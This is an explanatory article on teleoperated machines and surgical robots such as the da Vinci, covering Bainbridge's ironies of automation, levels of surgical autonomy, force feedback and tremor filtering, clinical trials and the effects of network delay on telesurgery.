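# Teleoperated surgery and flight simulators: when machines enhance an operator's skill and when they replace it

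## What a telechir is, and what it means to enhance or replace a skill

A telechir is a remotely controlled machine with "hands" and sensors that lets a person do skilled work as if on the spot. Nuclear laboratories use telechirs to handle radioactive material. Hospitals use them for keyhole surgery. The surgeon sits at a console with hand controls, pedals and a 3D view, and moves robotic instruments inside a patient on the other side of the room. A flight simulator is similar in that it has the controls and displays of an aircraft, but a computer model replaces the aircraft. Pilots can practise in it, and researchers can measure how well they fly.

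Both machines stand between a skilled person and the work. Designers can build them to extend the person's skill or to produce the result without it. The two approaches may look alike from outside while the machine is working. The difference becomes clear when it stops and somebody has to finish the operation or land the aircraft.

### From radioactive cells to the operating room

Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, built the forerunner of today's telechirs in the late 1940s. The operator stood on the safe side of a leaded-glass wall and moved a "master" arm, and metal tapes carried the motion to a matching "slave" arm among the radioactive material. The slave arm could move in three directions and turn about three axes, and the operator squeezed a hand to close its tongs. The tapes also carried force back to the operator, so if the tongs hit the bench,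 the operator's hand stopped too. Engineers use the term force feedback when the hand controls reproduce the forces on the remote instrument. In 1954 Goertz built hands whose electric motors returned some of the force, though Minsky (1980), in *Telepresence*, remarks that the old cables and pulleys gave a better sense of feel than later electric models.

The American engineer John W. Clark coined the word "telechirics" in the early 1960s, from the Greek for "far" and "hand". *Telechirics* (Thring, 1978) defines a telechir as a machine with vision and humanlike mechanical arms and hands, on a body that can move about. It must also be connected to the operator so fully that "his trained skill of hands and eyes" can do the complete task. Thring wanted telechirs for mining without miners underground, for deep water and for work with explosives. A surgical robot does not meet his definition, because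 its instruments do not look like hands and it does not walk around. It does meet the condition that matters for skill, because the surgeon uses their own training to do the operation.

Marvin Minsky, who founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, preferred the word "telepresence" because it stressed the quality of what the operator sees and feels. He imagined tiny hands with a sense of touch repairing blood vessels in the brain. Once a machine has good remote hands and sensors, a computer can drive them as well as a person can, and Minsky expected many operators to turn their tasks over to robots and become "supervisors". If he was right, the engineering that enhances an operator's skill also makes that skill easier to replace.

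In Britain, the telechir featured in a dispute about jobs. Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, an aircraft component maker with about 13,000 workers, faced redundancies and in January 1976 published a plan for some 150 alternative products. Elliott (1977), in *The Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign*, lists "telecheric" devices among them, for maintaining undersea oil rigs, fighting fires and mining. The reason Elliott gives is safety, because remote handling would spare divers the dangers of the deep sea. The stewards argued for skill separately, in proposals to organise work around closely knit production teams that would keep the abilities of shop-floor and office staff in constant use. A minister's answer in Hansard (1978) describes these proposals as job redesign to counter the de-skilling that comes with automation. The plan never went into effect, as O'Neill, Stapleton and colleagues recount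 in *A Discourse on AI and Society*.

The engineer Mike Cooley, one of the plan's leading figures, later compared two ways of modernising a lathe in his *Acceptance speech* for the 1981 Right Livelihood Award. Numerically controlled machine tools, which follow a program, had in his view proved "incredibly de-skilling". His group instead broke down a skilled turner's work into 180 elements and designed a computer interface around them, so that the turner still judged, for instance, how rigid the set-up was. In *The Golemic Approach*, the American engineer Lee Felsenstein (1979) similarly proposed devices that include the user in the feedback loop, and accepted that they demand more learning from the user than their robotic equivalents.

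### The operator's loop

A technician lifting a flask with Goertz's arms looks through the glass to see where the tongs are and decides to move them left and down. She gives the command by moving the master arm, and the slave arm moves in response. She then sees the tongs' new position, feels the pressure against her hand, and corrects her movement. This cycle of sensing, deciding, commanding, machine movement and feedback repeats many times a second, mostly without conscious thought.

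A designer can alter the loop without taking the decision away from the operator. Minsky describes a helmet that the engineer Steve Moulton linked to a camera on a rooftop in Philadelphia, so that the camera turned with the wearer's head. Moulton then doubled the ratio, making the camera turn 60 degrees when the head turned 30. The wearer felt as if he had a rubber neck, but he still chose where to look.

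Kinds of control differ in how much of this loop runs through the person:

- In teleoperation the person commands the machine's movements as they happen.
- In shared control the person and the machine act on the same controls or instrument at once. The surgeon guides the tool, say, while motors resist any movement towards a nerve.
- In supervisory control the person sets goals and monitors, and the machine makes the movements, with its own sensors closing the fast part of the loop.
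- Under full autonomy the whole loop runs inside the machine.

The main distinction, which the National Academies' *Telerobotics* takes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, is whether the operator continuously controls every movement or the robot has partial autonomy. Delay is one reason to give the robot some autonomy. Minsky mentions daylong transmission delays in operating the Viking landers on Mars, and nobody can steer an arm by feel with a delay that long. Unpredictable work is a reason to keep the operator in control. Many tasks in space are one of a kind, as Sheridan points out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, and special-purpose automatic devices for all of them would be too expensive and weigh too much.

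In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for surgery, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | A teleoperated surgical robot, even one that scales movements down |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control while the robot guides or restrains | "Virtual fixtures", software limits on where the tool can go |
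| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task and monitors it; the robot makes the movements | Stitching along a line that the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the surgeon selects or approves one | None from surgery; a powered artificial leg that adjusts to the wearer's intention to move |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | Only an analogy: a robotic trainee under a senior surgeon |
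| 5: full autonomy | The robot does the whole operation unaided | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

Teleoperation corresponds to Level 0 and shared control to Level 1. Supervisory control begins at Level 2, where the surgeon gives commands occasionally instead of continuously.

Real machines are hard to place on the scale, and published assessments differ. Yang and colleagues thought that some medical devices had already reached Level 3. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a 2021 review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, put commercial surgical robots "solidly" at Level 0. The assessments differ partly because the 2017 scale also covers artificial limbs. But the 2021 review also counts the Mako, a robot for joint replacement, as a working example of Level 1, assistance, so its claim about commercial robots was too broad.

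A more basic limit of the scale is that it ranks robots, and a robot's rank does not determine what happens to the surgeon's skill. If a hospital used a Level 2 stitching robot once a month and its surgeons stitched by hand the rest of the time, their skill would be in no danger. Yang and colleagues did warn that dexterity and basic surgical skills may decline as specialists shift towards diagnosis and decisions, but the definitions of the levels don't measure this.

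A flight simulator does not belong on such a scale because it does no work in the outside world. The pilot reads the instruments, decides what to do and moves the controls. A computer calculates how the modelled aircraft would respond, and the displays, and in some simulators a moving cabin, return the result. For the pilot, this loop is much the same as in flight. But the controls act on a model instead of a distant machine, so a crash does no damage and an instructor can stop, repeat or disrupt the flight. Sellen and Horvitz note in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* that airlines routinely inject faults so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. Instructors and researchers can also switch a simulated autopilot on and off and observe how it affects the pilot.

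### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case against leaving people to watch machines. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from flight decks.

Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and resuming control when it fails (takeover).

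An operator who takes over needs hand-eye skills to steady the process and cognitive skills to find the fault. Hand-eye skills involve reading instruments or images and moving the controls in response. Cognitive skills involve keeping track of the situation, planning the next step and recognising that something is wrong.

Hand-eye skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move and when. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones swung back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner when he returns to the controls. He then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction.

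Cognitive skills depend on practice too. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

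People are bad at monitoring, and it is no substitute for practice. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms help, but someone must notice when the alarm system breaks. When engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, faster and using more variables, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen.

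Operators take over from automation when something has already gone wrong, so they have to take unusual actions. At that point they should be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made them less skilled and busier. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone already in control could do. The most successful systems rarely need intervention, so they may need the most spending on training.

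The argument applies only where a person must take over when the automation fails. If a process can shut down automatically with little loss, Bainbridge accepts that. If a failure unfolds within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. Where engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant. These options are harder to apply to an aircraft in flight or a patient halfway through an operation.

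Automation does not always dull the operator's thinking, either. Bainbridge reports an experiment in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies, apparently because it freed them from steering, but in less depth when the problem was outside the aircraft. The effect on cognitive skill seems to depend on which part of the workload the machine takes over. Her paper gives no figure for how fast skill fades, which researchers later tried to measure in airline pilots using a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

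Training is only a partial remedy. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a highly realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies rather than drilling them in set responses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend her criticism to her own field, arguing that its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation can worsen the problems it is supposed to reduce.

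### Four questions about a machine and a skill

To enhance a skill is to let an operator do more while the operator's own skill still produces the result and stays in practice. To replace a skill is to produce the result without it, so that the operator watches or only approves. Four questions turn these definitions into something one can check:

- Who decides the movements, the operator or the machine?
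- Does the work keep the skill in practice?
- Can the operator finish the task if the machine stops?
- Can a newcomer still learn the skill?

The answers can differ. Bainbridge suggests letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. The machine would still decide most movements, but the operators would stay in practice. A surgeon at a console may decide every movement for years and still lack what might be called fallback skill, the ability to finish by another method when the machine fails or disengages. Operating by hand through a wide incision takes different skills from operating at a console.

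A workplace can fail the question about newcomers for a long time without anyone noticing. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. Cooley tells a story of what might follow. A designer from the first generation trained without workshop experience put a decimal point in the wrong place on a drawing of an igniter, a kind of spark plug for jet engines. The shop floor made the part ten times too big, and when the workers brought it to him, he did not see that anything was wrong. This is one anecdote from a campaigner, but it shows that the skill lost can be judgement rather than hand skill.

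Whether a machine enhances or replaces a skill also depends on which skill is meant, as the tremor filter shows. Everyone's hands tremble slightly, roughly eight to twelve times a second, while deliberate surgical movements are much slower. A surgical robot can therefore pass the slow part of the surgeon's motion to the instrument and suppress the fast part. Motion scaling is simpler because it reduces intended and unintended movement alike. At a setting of three to one, a hand movement of three centimetres moves the instrument's tip one centimetre, and a tremor of 0.3 millimetres shrinks to 0.1.

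Yang and colleagues put scaling at Level 0 because the output still represents the motion the surgeon wants. The same reasoning applies to the tremor filter, perhaps even more strongly. Attanasio and colleagues, however, describe Level 0 as exact replication of the surgeon's movements and treat compensation for periodic motion as Level 1 assistance. A tremor is close to periodic, so the filter falls on the border between Levels 0 and 1.

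The four questions give a more useful answer. The surgeon decides the movements, since the filter only removes motion and never starts any. Attanasio and colleagues would call the filter automatic, meaning predictable, rather than autonomous. The surgeon still practices choosing where to cut, judging depth and handling tissue, but practices steadiness less, or not at all, because a shaky hand no longer spoils the result. Some steadiness is physiological and can't be learned, but surgeons do learn to brace a wrist or rest a finger, and they have little reason to at the console.

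If only the filter fails, the surgeon can probably carry on with a less steady tip. If the whole robot fails, the operation continues by hand, and steady hands matter again. A newcomer who trains only at the console can learn to operate well without finding out how steady his hands are. A surgeon whose hands had begun to shake could still get good results at the console, but would be the wrong person to finish the operation by hand. So the filter enhances surgical skill as a whole and replaces one small component of it, which is worthwhile as long as somebody in the room still has steady hands.

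## How the da Vinci console extends a surgeon's hands in keyhole surgery

Keyhole surgery replaces one long cut with a few small ones. Olson (2009), in *Robotic Surgery, Human Fallibility, and the Politics of Care*, describes urologists at an American teaching hospital who made five or six half-inch incisions for a keyhole operation, but needed a ten-inch one to remove a kidney engulfed in cancer by open surgery. The keyhole surgeon passes a camera and long, thin instruments through the cuts and works from a screen, giving up much of what hands can ordinarily do.

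Each instrument pivots where it passes through the skin, like an oar in a rowlock, so the tip goes right when the hand goes left, and down when the hand goes up. The pivot also changes the size of the movement. With 20 cm of the shaft inside the patient and 10 cm outside, the tip travels twice as far as the hand, doubling any tremor. If the surgeon draws the instrument back until only 10 cm is inside, the tip travels half as far as the hand.

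A standard hand-held instrument can slide in and out, tilt in two directions, spin on its axis, and open and close its jaws. It has no wrist, so the surgeon has trouble driving a needle at an angle to the shaft. The video picture is usually flat, and the assistant holding the camera has to guess where the surgeon wants to look.

The da Vinci, a teleoperated robot made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, removes most of these obstacles. By mid-2026, hospitals had more than 11,700 of them and had used them for over 21.8 million operations, according to company figures in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe*.

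### One movement, from hand to tissue

The surgeon sits with her head in the viewer and her fingers in a pair of hand controllers. To move a needle 5 mm to the left, she moves her right hand 15 mm to the left. Sensors in the controller measure the movement. A computer filters out the tremor, divides the movement by the scaling ratio, in this case three, and works out how the robot's motors must turn to bring the instrument's tip 5 mm to the left in the camera's picture. Two cameras in a single rod film the instrument as it moves, and the viewer shows each eye its own image, so she sees depth.

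The computer calculates directions from the picture, which removes the reversal at the skin as long as the settings are right. Intuitive Surgical (2014) warns in its manual for an older model, the da Vinci Si, that the instruments may seem to move unnaturally if someone selects the wrong camera angle. The instrument also has a small wrist near its tip, which adds two movements to the five that a hand-held tool has.

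The da Vinci Si offered scaling ratios of 1.5:1, 2:1 and 3:1. At 1.5:1, a 15 mm hand movement would move the instrument tip 10 mm. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024) used a ratio of 7:1 on the newest model, da Vinci 5. At that ratio, the same hand movement would move the tip about 2 mm.

Scaling alone does not reduce tremor enough for the finest work. *Microsurgery Robots* puts the tremor of surgeons' hands at about 182 micrometres and says microsurgery requires accuracy as fine as 25 micrometres. A ratio of 3:1 reduces the tremor to 61 micrometres, and a ratio of 7:1 reduces it to 26. The filter removes the remaining tremor. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* describes a filter that removes any hand movement faster than six cycles a second.

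Scaling reduces the surgeon's reach. At 3:1, she would have to move her hand 30 cm to move the instrument's tip 10 cm, which may be farther than the controller can travel. She presses a clutch pedal to disconnect the hand controllers from the instruments, which stay still while she brings her hands back to a comfortable position. She then releases the pedal and matches her grip to the angle of the instrument's jaws to regain control. This is much like lifting a computer mouse that has reached the edge of the desk. Another pedal lets her steer the camera with her hands. If she takes her head out of the viewer, infrared sensors detect it and the arms stop.

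*Time-series and thematic analyses of clinical utilities and operational issues* (Suzuki, Hattori and Iwasaki, 2026) reviews 19 clinical studies from the da Vinci's early years, 2001 to 2004. Surgeons mentioned greater dexterity in 16 of the studies, depth perception in 12, and scaling and tremor filtering in seven. They also complained of cumbersome set-up in 12 and colliding arms in six. These counts don't measure how much each feature or problem helped or hindered the surgeons.

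Da Vinci 5 has far more computing power than its predecessors, but the surgeon still controls the camera and instruments and remains responsible for the operation (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

### Touch, lost and partly returned

The most common complaint in the early studies, reported in 16 of the 19, was the loss of touch. A hand-held keyhole instrument passes on some resistance through its shaft, although friction at the skin blurs it. The early consoles passed on none, so a surgeon tying a knot could not feel the thread tighten before it snapped.

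Surgeons learned to judge force by sight instead, from how tissue stretches or dents and how a thread pulls at the edges of a wound. This takes practice and works better for some tasks than others. Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025) note in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* that steady forces are harder to see, as when an instrument holds tissue under tension and nothing moves. Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026) observe in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* that judging by sight is also risky when an instrument is out of view.

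Still, experienced surgeons seem to have become good at judging tissue without feeling it. *Tactile Perception Technologies and Their Applications in Minimally Invasive Surgery* describes research in which a visual display of force helped people new to the robot more than it helped practised users. The practised users had presumably already developed a hand-eye skill that made up for the information the console had taken away.

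Da Vinci 5 restores part of the surgeon's sense of touch. Sensors at the instrument's tip measure push and pull forces about 1,000 times a second, and the hand controllers reproduce these forces at a low, medium or high setting. A gauge in the display also shows them. The surgeon does not feel the texture of the tissue or how hard the instrument's jaws squeeze. The feedback also does not steer her hand, as guidance forces would.

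Servais and colleagues tested the feature on 29 surgeons with little robotic experience, who sewed artificial models, pig bladder and pig aorta. Everyone did a first round without feedback, then 15 surgeons did three more rounds with it and 14 did three more without it. The group with feedback applied an average of 1.96 newtons, compared with 2.53 in the other group (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). The feedback group also made half as many errors, mainly because fewer threads broke or frayed, and raters saw less tissue trauma in their work on the pig organs. Their total time was not significantly shorter. Two of the five authors work for Intuitive, and the team used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction.

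Evidence from real operations also suggests that surgeons use less force with feedback on, but it is weaker. Kneuertz and colleagues, some of whom also work for Intuitive, analysed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons, most of them very experienced. The median force was 1.79 newtons with feedback off and 1.32 newtons at the high setting. But the surgeons chose their own settings, and may have turned the feedback up for delicate work, where they would have used less force anyway.

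Nishi and colleagues studied 13 rectal cancer operations by one surgeon. For an instrument that pulls tissue taut for cutting, the median peak force fell from 36 newtons with force feedback off to 10 at the medium setting. The surgeon never used the high setting because the resistance felt too strong for smooth pulling. Feedback was off only in the first three operations, so growing familiarity with the new machine may explain part of the fall. Both figures are puzzling because they exceed 6.5 newtons, which Kneuertz and colleagues describe as the limit above which the system does not quantify force.

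Whether gentler handling prevents damage is harder to establish. Kneuertz and colleagues cite an experiment on beagles with a Japanese robot, the Saroa, in which grasping forces above 2 newtons damaged the lung and liver more than other organs. These squeezing forces cannot be compared with the average forces below 2 newtons that they say da Vinci 5 can achieve at its medium and high settings, because da Vinci 5 records only pushing and pulling. Feedback does seem to reduce grasping force on robots that provide it for squeezing. In *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function* (Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues, 2023), six people moved grains of puffed rice with the Saroa, and their mean grasping force dropped from 2.14 newtons without feedback to 0.63 with it.

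*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* summarises a meta-analysis of 56 studies, which also found that surgeons applied less force and were more accurate with touch feedback, and that less experienced surgeons benefited most. But surgeons who learn with force feedback from the start may never become good at judging force by sight, a skill they would need on an older robot that lacks this feedback.

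American regulators cleared da Vinci 5 in March 2024, and it received European approval in July 2025 (Clarke, 2025). The force-feedback instruments did not receive European approval until September 2026, according to the company's announcement in APA-OTS's *Intuitive bringt Innovationen für das da Vinci 5 System in Europa voran* (2026). The American clearance for these instruments does not cover operations on children or on the heart. Intuitive also says the force-feedback needle driver is contraindicated for sewing when removing the womb or fibroids.

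### Who gains most at the bench

To compare the da Vinci console with hand-held keyhole instruments, Chandra, Nehra and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of laparoscopic and robotic assisted suturing performance by experts and novices*, had experts and novices suture repeatedly on a simulator with both. The novices were faster and smoother with the robot throughout, and moved the instruments less. The experts were also faster with the robot at first. By their last few attempts they took about the same time with either, though their instruments still travelled a shorter path with the robot.

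One would expect this if the robot mainly removes the difficulties of the keyhole, because the experts had spent years learning to cope with reversed movements and a rigid shaft, and the novices had not. The console enhances the surgeon's skill at sewing, since she still chooses where the needle goes and how tight to pull the thread. But it replaces the skill of working through a pivot, which she no longer uses or practises and will need again if she has to operate with a hand-held instrument.

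### Results in patients

Shorter paths and fewer broken threads matter to a patient only if they lead to fewer complications, better control of the disease or a faster recovery. Regulators did not require evidence of all these benefits in advance. Intuitive's *Important safety information* states that the evidence of safety and effectiveness for its X and Xi models did not include cancer outcomes such as survival.

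The best-known early trial, ROLARR, compared robotic with hand-held keyhole surgery for rectal cancer. Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 471 patients and counted how often the surgeon had to switch to open surgery, which happened in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the hand-held ones. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The odds ratio was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.21, so the data were consistent with anything from a large benefit to a modest harm from using the robot.

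The surgeons in the trial had typically done more hand-held operations than robotic ones, so this result partly reflects their greater practice with hand-held tools. When the trial's statisticians later allowed for each surgeon's previous operations, the robot's estimated advantage grew. Conversely, if a hospital reserves its robot for its best surgeons, their skill will make the robot look better than it is in an ordinary comparison of patient records. Randomising patients does not remove the bias from surgeons' skill unless the surgeons are equally good with both tools.

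Later trials have been more favourable to the robot. In the Chinese REAL trial, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 1,200 patients with cancer of the middle or lower rectum. Within three years, the cancer returned at or near the original site in 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0% after hand-held keyhole surgery. Overall survival did not differ significantly.

In *Robot-assisted versus conventional minimally invasive oesophagectomy for oesophageal squamous cell carcinoma (RAMIE)*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported five-year results for 362 patients with cancer of the oesophagus. They designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that robotic surgery is not worse than conventional keyhole surgery by more than a set margin. The trial showed this, and the survival figures suggest that robotic surgery may be better. Patients in the robotic group died at about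 71% of the rate in the other group (hazard ratio 0.71), and the confidence interval, 0.51 to 0.97, excludes equal death rates. However, complications and conversions to open surgery were comparable, so it is unclear how the robot would have improved survival. One trial with an upper limit so close to 1 is not enough to establish a survival benefit.

*Robotic versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy (PORTAL)*, a 2026 report of a trial at seven high-volume Chinese centres, makes a different comparison, between robotic and open surgery. In a pancreatoduodenectomy, the surgeon removes the head of the pancreas and part of the gut, then has to join several delicate ducts and vessels. Patients took an average of 12.1 days to recover basic functions after robotic surgery and 16.0 days after open surgery. The robotic operations took half an hour longer, and the hospital stay cost about a fifth more. Complications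 that needed drugs or further treatment affected 23.5% of the robotic group and 34.4% of the open group.

Some of this benefit probably comes from the small cuts, which hand-held keyhole surgery also offers. But few surgeons can do this operation well with hand-held instruments. If the robot lets more of them operate through small cuts, patients benefit from the enhanced skill, even though the trial cannot separate the robot's effect from that of the cuts. The surgeons in PORTAL all had credentials for the procedure, so the result may not hold at a hospital that has just bought its first robot.

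The trials show smaller and less consistent gains than the bench tests, partly because clumsy movements cause only some bad outcomes. The disease, the patient's general health, the decision where to cut and the care after the operation also matter. Suppose 10% of patients have a serious complication and clumsy movements cause a fifth of these. A robot that prevented half of the complications caused by clumsy movements would lower the overall rate from 10% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group, far more than any of the trials above had. Surgeons in trials also tend to be experts, who have the least clumsiness to correct. The REAL result suggests that better movements can benefit patients when the surgeon works in a narrow space like the lower pelvis, where rigid instruments work worst.

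### When the robot stops

A serious fault can leave instruments inside the patient, perhaps still holding tissue. Intuitive Surgical's Si manual distinguishes faults the team can override from those that require a restart. For a restart, staff take out all the instruments, switch the system off and on, and put the instruments back. The console has no picture for part of that time. If an instrument's jaws have closed on tissue and the system cannot open them, someone at the bedside releases them by hand with a special tool. If the robot loses mains power, its battery is meant to let staff remove the equipment safely rather than finish the operation.

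When a restart does not help, the surgeon must switch to another method. For open surgery, the team removes the instruments and camera, disconnects the robot's arms from the tubes in the patient's skin, and moves the arms away. The surgeon, who has been at the console outside the sterile area, scrubs, puts on a gown and gloves, and takes over at the table. The manual explains how to remove the robot, but the rest of the switch depends on the surgeon.

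Suzuki and colleagues found malfunctions in four of their 19 early studies. In one type of malfunction, a hook came off an instrument and the surgeon switched to open surgery. In another, the 3D camera failed and the surgeon continued with hand-held keyhole instruments.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) examined 10,624 reports to the American regulator from 2000 to 2013, about three quarters of which concerned malfunctions. Surgeons restarted the system in 3.1% of the reported events and converted to a non-robotic technique in 7.3%, or roughly 780 cases. American surgeons did well over a million robotic operations in those years, so there was fewer than one reported conversion per thousand operations. The true rate is probably higher, because hospitals do not report every fault.

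Surgeons need their fallback skill much more often than these figures suggest, because most conversions happen while the robot is working normally. In ROLARR, about one robotic operation in 12 ended as open surgery. A surgeon may convert because of heavy bleeding, scar tissue or a tumour she cannot safely reach. She must then finish by hand an operation that has already proved difficult.

Console work exercises part of that skill. The surgeon still has to know the anatomy, recognise the right layer of tissue and decide what to do about bleeding. But she gets no practice in handling organs directly or using hand-held instruments. The trainees whom Olson observed had trained extensively in keyhole and robotic techniques, and the open kidney operation was relatively new to them. They had a senior surgeon at the table with them. A hospital can compensate for a console surgeon's weak open-surgery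 skills in the same way, by keeping someone within reach who still performs open operations. If the console is in another city, that person has to be where the patient is.

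## Operating on a patient in another city

The surgeon's console usually stands a few metres from the patient, but it can also be in another hospital because the robot receives the surgeon's movements as data. Surgeons call this telesurgery. In September 2001, the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux sat at a console in New York and used a robot named ZEUS to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, describe an operation with ZEUS from New York that year as the world's first telesurgery. However, Ferreira, Sugai and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, mention a remote needle puncture about three years earlier.

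Progress was slow for the next two decades, probably because robots were limited and networks unreliable. Ferreira and colleagues searched the urology literature in June 2024 and found only 54 patients in six studies, all but one of them in China. None of the studies had a comparison group. Surgeons finished every operation without switching to open surgery, but teams are more likely to publish a new technique when it goes well.

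### The first randomised trial

In January 2026 The BMJ published *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* by Wang, Xia and colleagues, who randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to robotic surgery by a surgeon in another city or in the same hospital. The surgeons removed either a cancerous prostate or a kidney tumour, leaving the rest of the kidney in place. Both groups had the same type of robot, made by Edge Medical of Shenzhen, which is listed among the authors' affiliations.

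Every link connected Beijing with Hefei, Hangzhou, Harbin or Urumqi, between 1,000 and 2,800 km away. Surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in those cities, and surgeons there operated on patients in Beijing. All the surgeons had done more than 500 robotic operations.

An operation counted as a success if it went to plan, with no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, no change of method and no postponement because of a faulty robot. It counted as a failure if the distant surgeon had to hand over to a local one. The surgical teams judged success themselves, using criteria fixed in advance.

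| | Telesurgery | Local robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients operated on as assigned | 32 | 31 |
| Successes among them | 32 | 30 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135 min |
| Tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 3% | 16% |
| Surgeon's median workload score (lower is easier) | 29 | 48 |
| First assistant's median workload score | 48 | 40.5 |

The one failure happened in the local surgery group, when equipment crushed a cable before an operation. The patient had successful surgery three days later. The main analysis gives slightly different figures, 36 successes out of 36 for telesurgery and 34 out of 36 for local surgery, because it includes nine patients who withdrew. The statisticians estimated these patients' outcomes, so the second local failure and four of the telesurgery successes seem to be estimates rather than observed results. Patients withdrew because they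 lacked confidence in Chinese robots or in telesurgery, and most chose surgery with a da Vinci robot instead.

Some of the results look too good. Distance should not make a surgeon cut more cleanly around a tumour, and the difference in tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue could easily be due to chance. The surgeons also rated their workload lower in telesurgery, possibly, as Wang and colleagues suggest, because they knew which kind of operation they were doing.

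### What 32 successes can establish

The trial tested whether telesurgery was non-inferior to local surgery, with a margin of 10 percentage points. If local surgery succeeds 98 times in 100, telesurgery could succeed as few as 89 times and still count as non-inferior. The estimated difference was 2 points in favour of telesurgery, with a 95% credible interval from 3 points worse to 15 points better. The lower end of that interval is within the margin, so telesurgery met the criterion for non-inferiority.

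With no earlier trial to go by, clinicians and engineers used their judgement to agree on the margin, after looking at success rates for the da Vinci at different periods, which ranged from 79.2% to 96.5%. The margin allowed for ten extra failures in 100 operations, but most of the failures they had in mind were handovers to a local surgeon at a second console, which need not harm the patient.

A small trial cannot rule out uncommon failures. If telesurgery failed 9% of the time, about one in 20 trials of 32 operations would still have no failures. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence would take about 300 operations without a failure. The trial does make it unlikely that distance often causes trouble when the network is good and the surgeons are experts.

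The trial also compared equally experienced surgeons using the same robot, which is the right way to isolate the effect of distance. But a patient in a remote town may have to choose between telesurgery, a long journey and a less experienced local surgeon, and the trial did not compare those.

### How delay damages control

A surgeon who works through a delay sees where the instrument was a moment ago. If its tip is moving at 50 mm per second, it is 2.5 mm ahead of the picture with a delay of 50 milliseconds (ms), and 15 mm ahead with a delay of 300 ms. With the longer delay, if she stops her hand when the picture shows the tip at the edge of a tumour, the tip has already gone 15 mm past it. She pulls back, sees that correction late as well, and pulls back too far. If the delay is long enough, each correction arrives when the tip is already swinging the other way, and makes the swing larger.

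Operators can avoid this by making a small movement, then waiting until the video shows the result before deciding on the next one. This is stable but slow, because 200 small movements with a 300 ms wait after each add a minute to the task. It also works badly when the target is moving or bleeding. Motion scaling helps. At 3:1, the same hand speed moves the tip at only 17 mm per second, so the tip travels 5 mm instead of 15 during a 300 ms delay.

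Wang and colleagues report average network round-trip times ranging from 20.1 ms between Beijing and Hefei to 47.5 ms between Beijing and Urumqi. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and takes at least 28 ms to cover the 5,600 km round trip to Urumqi.

The surgeon's total delay is longer than the network delay because the system also has to compress and display the video and move the robot's arms. Tai and colleagues measured some of these stages separately in 18 patients, using the same model of robot. On average, the network took 38 ms, video coding 20 ms and the display 21 ms. If these delays add up, the total was about 80 ms, not counting the motors. In that time, an instrument moving at 50 mm per second would travel 4 mm before the surgeon saw it.

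Published figures often blur this distinction. Ferreira and colleagues list "total latency" values from 31.5 to 254 ms. In two of the series they list, surgeons in Qingdao used the same model of robot to operate on patients a little under 200 km away, yet the listed delay is 31.5 ms for one and 176 ms for the other, probably because the two teams measured different things.

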